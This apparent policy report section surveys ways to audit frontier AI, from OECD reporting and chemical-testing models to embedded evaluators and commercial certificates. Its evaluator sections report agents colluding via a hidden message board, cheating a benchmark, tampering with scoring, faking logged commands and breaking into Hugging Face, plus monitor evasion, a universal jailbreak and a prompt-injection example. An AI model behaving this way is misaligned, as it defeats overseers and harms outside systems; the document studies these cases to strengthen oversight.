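The safety principle the letter cited rules out "unreasonable" safety and security risks throughout a system's lifecycle, including under foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The Recommendation does not define "unreasonable", so each government must interpret it for itself. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

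The accountability principle would be more useful to an auditor. Under it, developers should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that they can answer inquiries, and should manage risk systematically at every stage. It has no provision for letting an outsider check any of this. An OECD committee must report by 2029 on how the Recommendation is working, but it will review the instrument and how governments use it, not individual developers.

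### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD's most direct dealings with frontier developers come from a voluntary code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The code sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025.

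*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first round of answers. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The question closest to this report's subject, in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is whether the organisation uses "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks, and if so how. A developer could answer yes whether it hired a consultant for a week or gave evaluators months of access to its models.

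The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check whether they are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. In a disclaimer on the web page that lists the reports, the OECD states that a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

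The pilot rules contain some elements of an audit. The OECD may ask an organisation for non-public supporting information, and may remove it from the list if its answers prove inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match them. But since OECD staff don't verify the answers, somebody else would normally have to discover the discrepancy. Removal is also a light penalty, because the organisation loses only its listing on a web page.

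Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described their safety testing but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Some frontier developers mainly cited policies they had already published and were vague about how those policies worked in practice. The study recommends that each report state which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. The study is unlikely to be biased against the companies, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published it, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

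An OECD analysis (2025) was more positive and found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It relied on the same unverified reports, so it is better evidence of what companies say they do than of what they actually do.

Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) says it distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. A guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains that the new version replaces purely written answers with a mix of multiple choice and text. This should make reports easier to compare, which Bogen and colleagues had found difficult, but it does not make them more reliable.

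By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list had 25 reports dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026. Most come from organisations that are nowhere near the frontier, including the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school. Among the developers of large models, the participation was as follows:

| Developer | Participation by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reports in 2025 and 2026 |
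| Google | Took part in the first round |
| Cohere | Report in 2026 |
| Amazon | Report in 2025, and a pledge to use version 2.0 |
| Mistral AI | A pledge to use version 2.0, but no report listed |
| Meta, xAI | No report listed |
| Chinese developers | No report listed |

The first round was open only to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments) or had adhered to the AI Principles. This excluded companies based in China. Meta and xAI were eligible, but a company with something to hide can easily avoid questions by staying out of a voluntary scheme.

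### How the OECD checks chemical tests

The OECD's chemicals programme shows how it could do more. In the 1970s some governments discovered that laboratories had sent them fraudulent safety studies. Countries were also wasting money by requiring companies to repeat tests already done elsewhere. The OECD addressed both problems with Mutual Acceptance of Data, a system under which a safety study done properly in one participating country counts in all of them. It rests on the binding *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981).

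The system has four steps, which the OECD (2015) explains in a set of questions and answers:

1. A laboratory tests a chemical by an agreed OECD method and follows the OECD's rules for planning, running and recording studies, known as Good Laboratory Practice.
2. Inspectors from the laboratory's own country visit it periodically and audit a random selection of its studies.
3. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries evaluate the national inspectors, partly by watching them carry out a full inspection.
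4. If the inspectors pass, the other countries in the system must accept studies from the laboratories they oversee, and can't ask for a study to be repeated.

A government that has to accept a study may still interpret the results differently, ask for additional tests, or ban the chemical. This probably made the system much easier for governments to agree to, because they gave up the right to demand duplicate tests but kept control over what people may sell.

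An OECD member that has not had a successful evaluation must accept other countries' studies, but other countries need not accept its studies. The OECD's undated country list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, shows several such members, including Chile, Iceland and Luxembourg. Large countries undergo evaluation too. The 2022 visits included one to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*.

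Non-members can join once their inspectors pass, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had done so by 2015. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year by avoiding duplication. The estimate does not show how much fraud the inspections prevent.

### The same system for AI

Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan each required developers to test whether a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Under a system like the one for chemicals, an American developer would run the test once, by an agreed method. American inspectors would check the records. They might come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. British and Japanese inspectors would sometimes observe the American inspectors at work. Britain and Japan would have to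 accept the test as valid, but Japan could still decide the result was alarming and keep the model off its market.

The record-keeping rules of Good Laboratory Practice would transfer well to AI safety testing. Under them, one named person is responsible for each study and approves a written plan. The laboratory must record any departure from the plan and archive the raw data, so an inspector can reconstruct the study long afterwards. A developer that followed similar rules would find it harder to run a test several times and report only the most reassuring result, or to test a different version of the model from the one it released.

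The Good Laboratory Practice rules don't require a laboratory to be independent of the company whose chemical it tests, so in an AI version a developer's own staff could run the evaluations. That would avoid the shortage of outside evaluators but make the system very dependent on government inspectors. Compliance also wouldn't show that the developer had chosen good tests, because the rules cover how a laboratory works and not the scientific merit of its methods.

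In the chemicals system, more than 160 agreed test methods deal with scientific merit, and the OECD has amended the collection almost every year. AI has no comparable collection, and an AI test can become useless within months because models come to score close to full marks on it. Some models can also recognise that they are being evaluated and might behave differently as a result, a problem that chemical testing doesn't have.

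The ten-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. An inspectorate that passed in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would not yet be due for another visit. AI inspectorates might need visits every year or two, which would be expensive for the few countries with qualified inspectors.

Finally, chemical companies accept inspections because governments demand safety studies before they register or license many products. An AI developer has little reason to submit to inspected testing in a country that requires no tests. Mutual acceptance therefore has to come after national testing rules and can't replace them.

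### Peer review in taxation

The OECD's tax work shows that governments will publicly criticise one another. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes checks whether countries help foreign tax authorities, for example by telling them who owns a company or bank account. It has 172 participating jurisdictions, according to RegFollower, a tax news site. China is one of them, so the OECD can host a body much wider than its own membership.

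Reviewers look first at a country's laws and then at what it does in practice. A group of members approves each report before the full membership adopts it. In April 2026 the Forum published eight reviews, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026). The reviews of Guinea, Montserrat and Niue covered only the law, because there was too little practice to judge. Many countries would also have too little practice to judge if the OECD reviewed AI oversight today.

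The tax reviews suggest that governments don't always go easy on each other in peer review, even though their own turn is coming. In one earlier set of ratings, four jurisdictions failed, including Luxembourg, an OECD member (International Tax Review, *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum*). But a poor rating for Luxembourg does other governments little harm. They might be more cautious about failing the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are.

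Tax reviewers can also draw on feedback from countries that have requested information from the country under review. In the latest monitoring, 53 members supplied more than 800 pieces of feedback, and 10 jurisdictions are now under closer follow-up, according to the OECD's *Enhanced monitoring report on the implementation of the standard on transparency* (2026). AI reviewers would lack such feedback because governments rarely ask each other for evidence about AI models. An agreement allowing these requests, and requiring a reply within a fixed time, would be useful in itself and would also let reviewers measure how governments respond.

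### Certifying countries and enforcing it through trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and check whether each government meets them. It would work rather like an accreditation body, with national regulators in the place of auditors.

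Governments would enforce the standards through trade. Participating countries could refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country at any stage of production. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Certification could require a country to impose both restrictions.

The proposal borrows from existing bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, monitor whether jurisdictions adopt good regulations and, in some cases, whether governments enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force has its secretariat at the OECD, which could presumably house an AI equivalent.

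The main attraction of this approach is that trade pressure could reach countries that would never volunteer for inspection. The approach would also leave confidential models and records with national regulators, which should make governments more willing to join. But it has three serious difficulties.

Import bans are hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and as AI spreads, nearly every product will have some AI in its supply chain. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be narrower and easier to enforce. Export controls on chips are also more practical because there are few manufacturers, although such controls matter less to a country that makes its own chips.

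Another problem is that the threat works best against small economies. Few governments could afford to stop importing American or Chinese goods, but those two countries' oversight matters most. The scheme would probably need both as founding members, each willing to accept the other's verdict on its regulators.

Certifying a country also provides little information about any particular model, because even a competent regulator can miss a dangerous flaw. Reviewers could reduce this problem by re-examining a few of the regulator's decisions about individual models, but they would need some of the access that the proposal leaves to national authorities.

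### Comparison with the nuclear agency

Some people want stronger international powers, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that governments have not diverted material to weapons, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* mentions a partly similar idea for AI, in which inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them.

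The comparison is strongest for finding secret projects. A large data centre, like an enrichment plant, is expensive and uses specialised equipment, so it is hard to hide. An agency that tracked chips and power use could probably detect an undeclared one.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for judging safety. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium is present and compare it with the government's records. An inspector who finds 100,000 chips running knows how much computing is possible, but not whether someone is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. After training, a thief or an employee can copy the model onto a few storage drives and take it elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need access to computing records and to the model itself. Rival governments would also have to trust the results, which calls for the treaty-grade assurance discussed in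 a later section.

Nuclear inspections also depend on a bargain that would not suit AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to offer. A similar bargain for AI would largely exempt the United States and China and concentrate inspections on countries with no frontier developers.

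*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, lists problems that designers of an AI agency would still have to solve. They include how to verify AI development reliably, how to balance global representation against the interests of the leading AI countries, and how to respond to violations. The OECD is poorly placed to solve the last two because China is not a member and OECD Decisions bind only governments that consent to them.

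### Whether the OECD could take on the job

The table applies this report's six questions to the existing Hiroshima reports and to two possible successors.

| Question | Hiroshima reports | Chemical-style system for AI | Nuclear-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | There is none | The national government | The agency |
| Who pays? | Not applicable | The government or the developer, depending on national law | Member governments |
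| Against what standard? | None, since the OECD only collects answers | Agreed test methods and record-keeping rules | A treaty |
| With what access? | What the developer writes, and anything extra it agrees to supply | Test facilities and raw records | Data centres, computing records and possibly models |
| Who sees the result? | The public | The regulators that receive the tests | The agency's board and member governments |
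| Who can act on it? | The OECD, by removing a listing | Each government, in its own market | Member governments acting together |

The best argument for an OECD role is its experience. It has helped governments agree on technical methods, trained inspectors and organised visits between countries since long before frontier AI became a concern. Several leading developers already send it reports, and the G7 has asked it to monitor the code of conduct. A new organisation would need years to build similar relationships.

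The OECD has much less to offer as an auditor of developers. It has no right to inspect models or companies, and it does not test models. It says its current AI plans include collecting data on computing capacity and investment, widening participation in the Hiroshima reports, and building a toolkit for policymakers. It could hire specialists, but it would compete for them with developers and the government institutes that already do this work. Its members would also have to agree unanimously, or at least without objection, to give it new powers, so the United States alone could block them.

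The OECD could more realistically oversee national inspectors, as it does for chemicals. This could start with the few governments that already test frontier models and expand as others gain the expertise. China could in principle join without becoming an OECD member, as India did for chemicals, though it would have to let foreign inspectors watch its own at work. The system's strength would depend on national laws, because inspectors without the power to demand records would have little for foreign colleagues to evaluate.

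The OECD could improve the Hiroshima reports much sooner. Only a handful come from frontier developers, so a small team could check a few important claims in each of those by using the existing right to request non-public information. For instance, if a developer claims to use outside evaluators, the team could ask for the contract, the dates of access and the evaluators' full report. If the developer refused, the OECD could publish the refusal next to the claim.

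## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

When frontier developers say they use outside evaluators, they usually mean one of a few specialist groups or a government institute. The most active group is METR, whose work since 2023 is the best record of what outsiders can learn when developers invite them in. Evaluators now see far more than they did in 2023, but developers still decide when to give them access, what they may examine and, often, how much they may publish.

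### METR's work from 2023 to 2026

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the team early versions to test. The testers examined whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at all three. But they could not train the model further for these tasks, and they never saw the final version, which could handle longer texts, so their finding applied to a somewhat weaker model. METR later said it did not consider its work an audit or meaningful oversight.

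When METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, its evaluators could also read the model's reasoning, the text a model writes to itself while working on a task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of this text exposed many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence, though such a checklist is reliable only if the company answers it accurately.

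OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors give it a lot of control over what they disclose. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of the clauses. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish. Results from unreleased models are confidential, as are the contract terms. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and check facts, but the clauses do not limit refusals to those grounds.

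OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, either money or free use of its models, and none of it depends on the findings. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of companies' models.

In early 2026, METR moved from testing models to examining how companies use them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

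The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI agent and tried to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's real agents. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read an AI agent's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only while models plan in text that a monitor can read. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

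METR has also published a test of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews companies' written arguments about risk. Anthropic argued in its first such report, from the summer of 2025, that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge what the redactions would hide from the public.

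In 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the second version. The review found Anthropic's presentation of its evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

The next review was much less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so its verdict does not mean that the risk was high. METR published its original review and an updated version that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences.

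A reviewer chosen by the company published an unwelcome conclusion, which is some evidence that the arrangement works. But the review appeared in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for about three months, and it is most useful to find weaknesses in the argument for releasing a model before the release.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's most revealing engagement followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and the conditions under which they worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

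On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, so they spent six days on its premises in total. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

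OpenAI gave the outside evaluators about 1,300 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and wrote, including its reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The trouble began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Its creators had unintentionally included many impossible tasks, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the total, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal server for software packages, and one agent discovered that it could leave messages there.

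Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that the scoring system would also check how they got their answers. They spent the following days on joint projects to fool or tamper with this check. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

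As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check. The agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents also learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always as small tests that were easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Still, an auditor of AI agents can no longer assume that the logs are accurate.

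The investigators had far more material than three people could read, since a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). So they gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out that it had misled them.

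The extra visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. On that visit they also discovered that "PHASEONE" was usually the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and would probably have published that mistake if the investigation had ended after two days.

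Much remained outside the agreed questions:

- The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.
- They covered almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July, although OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising its own systems after the 13th.
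- They could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either.

The last limit especially affects the explanation of the attack. Without the model, the investigators could not repeat the exercise with only solvable tasks, or with clearer instructions, to see whether the agents still misbehaved. They had to base their explanation mostly on what the agents wrote at the time.

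OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state that they noted in the report any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future "impacted judgment calls" during editing.

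### British government testing

UK AISI is part of the British government, which set it up in 2023 without any legal power to demand a model. It has therefore tested models by agreement with developers, as CAISI does in the United States. It does not depend on developers' fees, though, because taxpayers fund it.

Developers often give it more access to a model than the public gets. In some tests it works with the cybersecurity filters switched off to measure what the model could do without them, and in others it attacks the safeguards directly. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company's partnerships with the two institutes have led to concrete improvements to its systems.

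UK AISI's published test of GPT-5.5 is a good example of an attack on safeguards. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious hacking requests that its safeguards were supposed to block. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden material across the whole set. They then built software to apply the pattern automatically over long tasks. This was more realistic than typing one request at a time, because a determined criminal could also build such software.

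Tests like these can themselves cause harm. On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began an exercise in which models had to break into simulated computer networks. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, but did not explicitly tell them how they could use it. In 19 cases, models did things outside the simulation that the institute had not authorised. OpenAI (2026) reports that two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which, among other things, registered accounts with outside services. The other 17 involved another company's models. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the exercise began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

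### What an outside assessment is for

These engagements had different aims, so a good result in one does not necessarily support the claims that another examined. The Frontier Model Forum divides third-party assessments into three groups by purpose:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or examining the whole argument from results to conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong here.
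- Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, which the assessor usually chooses. METR's capability tests and UK AISI's attacks on safeguards are examples.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or labour that it lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to try out their own scenarios on a version that answers any request, and to judge how much it would help a novice.

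When a test is very expensive, confirming the company's own work can be the only practical choice for outside evaluators. In 2025 OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, to do serious biological or cyber harm. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods over several weeks instead. It changed some of the methods in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

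But confirmation can also miss problems. A reviewer who looks only at a test's design will miss mistakes in how staff ran it, and one who reads only documents will learn how safeguards should work but not how they perform under stress.

In its May 2026 guidance on test quality, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test supports a claim about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. The kind of claim determines the right harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. Evaluators should normally give all models the same harness to compare them fairly, but should use the best harness available and a generous budget to find out the most a model can do.

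In one UK AISI test on simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to describe such scores as lower limits. This creates a problem for developers, who need an upper limit to make a safety case that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

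The guidance also lists ways in which scores can mislead. A model may refuse the task, have seen the answers in training, face an impossible task, do badly on purpose because it recognises the test, or cheat. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's successes and threw out those that came from cheating.

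Following this advice would make evaluation reports much easier to interpret. But OpenAI was writing about tests of its own products, and its guidance barely addresses who may publish the results. It also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model tends to pursue goals its developers did not intend, which was the central issue in the Hugging Face incident.

### Reviews of whether a company keeps its own rules

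A company can pass every outside test and still break its own safety framework, for instance by skipping a required approval. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from GovAI, proposes that independent reviewers check for such breaches. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews before the paper appeared.

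As in any audit, the reviewer would first turn the framework's promises into checkable criteria. The reviewer would then look for records that show whether the company met them, interview staff, and perhaps inspect its technical systems.

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a review, which differ in ambition. In the least ambitious, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place, which would tell outsiders almost nothing. In the most ambitious, an accounting firm works with specialists and has access to documents, staff and technical systems. The company publishes a summary every year and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

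Even the full version does not assess whether the framework is any good. But some companies define the risk they will accept partly by what their rivals have released, so proof that rivals are keeping their promises could reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners.

The table applies this report's six questions to the Hugging Face investigation, UK AISI's testing and the most ambitious compliance review.

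| Question | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | UK AISI testing | Compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | OpenAI | The government, but the developer has to agree | The developer |
| Who pays? | The evaluators, with free computing from OpenAI | The British government | The developer |
| Against what standard? | None, only seven agreed questions | UK AISI's own tests, with no pass mark | The developer's safety framework |
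| With what access? | Transcripts, messages and staff | Models, sometimes with safeguards off | Documents, staff and technical systems |
| Who sees the result? | The public, after redactions by OpenAI | The developer, and the public if UK AISI publishes | The public gets a summary, and selected parties get details |
| Who can act on it? | OpenAI | The developer | The developer |

### Criticism and the companies' replies

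The developer can refuse to take part in any of these arrangements, and only the developer can act on the results. Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators generally get access at the developer's discretion, and that these evaluators have rarely been able to test an unreleased model more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests allowing more than 20 working days for the most demanding work, such as studying a model's internals.

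Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that more time with a finished model would still not be enough. It points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

Other critics doubt the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down the job.

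That is a fair criticism by the standard for American financial auditors, who must appear independent as well as be independent. METR's critical review in May suggests that METR doesn't simply protect Anthropic. But readers can't see whether an evaluator softened its conclusions before publication, and the Hugging Face investigators' remark about their judgment calls suggests that this concern is realistic.

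The companies mostly reply that they have secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study such information in private and publish their reasoned conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need and to show beforehand that they can protect it.

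Outsiders add risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In July 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Evaluators take precautions against such risks. For example, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for the most sensitive projects. Keeping outsiders away would not solve the problem, since OpenAI's own tests led to the Hugging Face break-in.

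Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments can be safer than remote ones. Evaluators can work in secure rooms on the company's own computers, so nobody has to send sensitive material or passwords over the internet. Companies could also adopt a rule from American banking that bars some senior examiners from taking a paid job at a bank for a year after supervising it. If such measures work, companies with secrets to protect still have good reason to control how evaluators handle information, but less reason to withhold it.

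Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk its rivals can avoid by refusing evaluation. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as one way to reassure companies. These could let a developer withdraw before publication, but a company would be most likely to use one when the findings were bad.

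In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The next month Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

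More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make these arrangements credible. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked, and no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture seems to fail the second condition because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

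Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A developer that denied a request for information would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Serious concerns that the company failed to resolve would go to its board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, concerns that remained unresolved would then go to a government agency, which could force the company to act only if it had the legal power.

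## Certificates on sale today and the proposed AI Assurance Levels

Any AI company can hire an auditing firm and show customers the resulting certificate or report, though few will ever host a team of embedded evaluators. The best-known products are ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. They give business customers useful information, but they don't show how thoroughly anyone has checked a frontier developer's safety claims. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to show this.

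### What a company can buy now

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. To earn a certificate, a company must, among other things, adopt an AI policy, assess risks, put people in charge of them and correct its mistakes. A certifier reads the company's documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check every year.

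The standard does not set a maximum level of danger or list tests that a model must pass. A company could follow its procedures faithfully, decide that a serious risk was acceptable, and keep its certificate.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls over its information systems. The accountant applies criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over several months. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might sample former employees and check how soon the company closed their accounts.

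The company decides which systems the report covers, so a report on a developer's business chatbot need not include the computers the developer uses to train new models. The AICPA is revising its criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing how an AI product behaves. It is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures them. Testers run thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeat the tests at least quarterly, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). For example, a tester might hide an instruction in an email to see whether a customer-service agent will reveal someone else's address. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter,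 according to the accounting firm Sensiba.

AIUC-1's weak point is its oversight. Firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 can get accreditation from a separate body, such as the American accreditor ANAB. AIUC writes its own standard, accredits the auditors who apply it and sells the insurance. As an insurer, it wants accurate tests because it pays when an agent causes a covered loss. But it also gains when more companies buy certificates, and no outside accreditor checks whether it puts sales ahead of accuracy.

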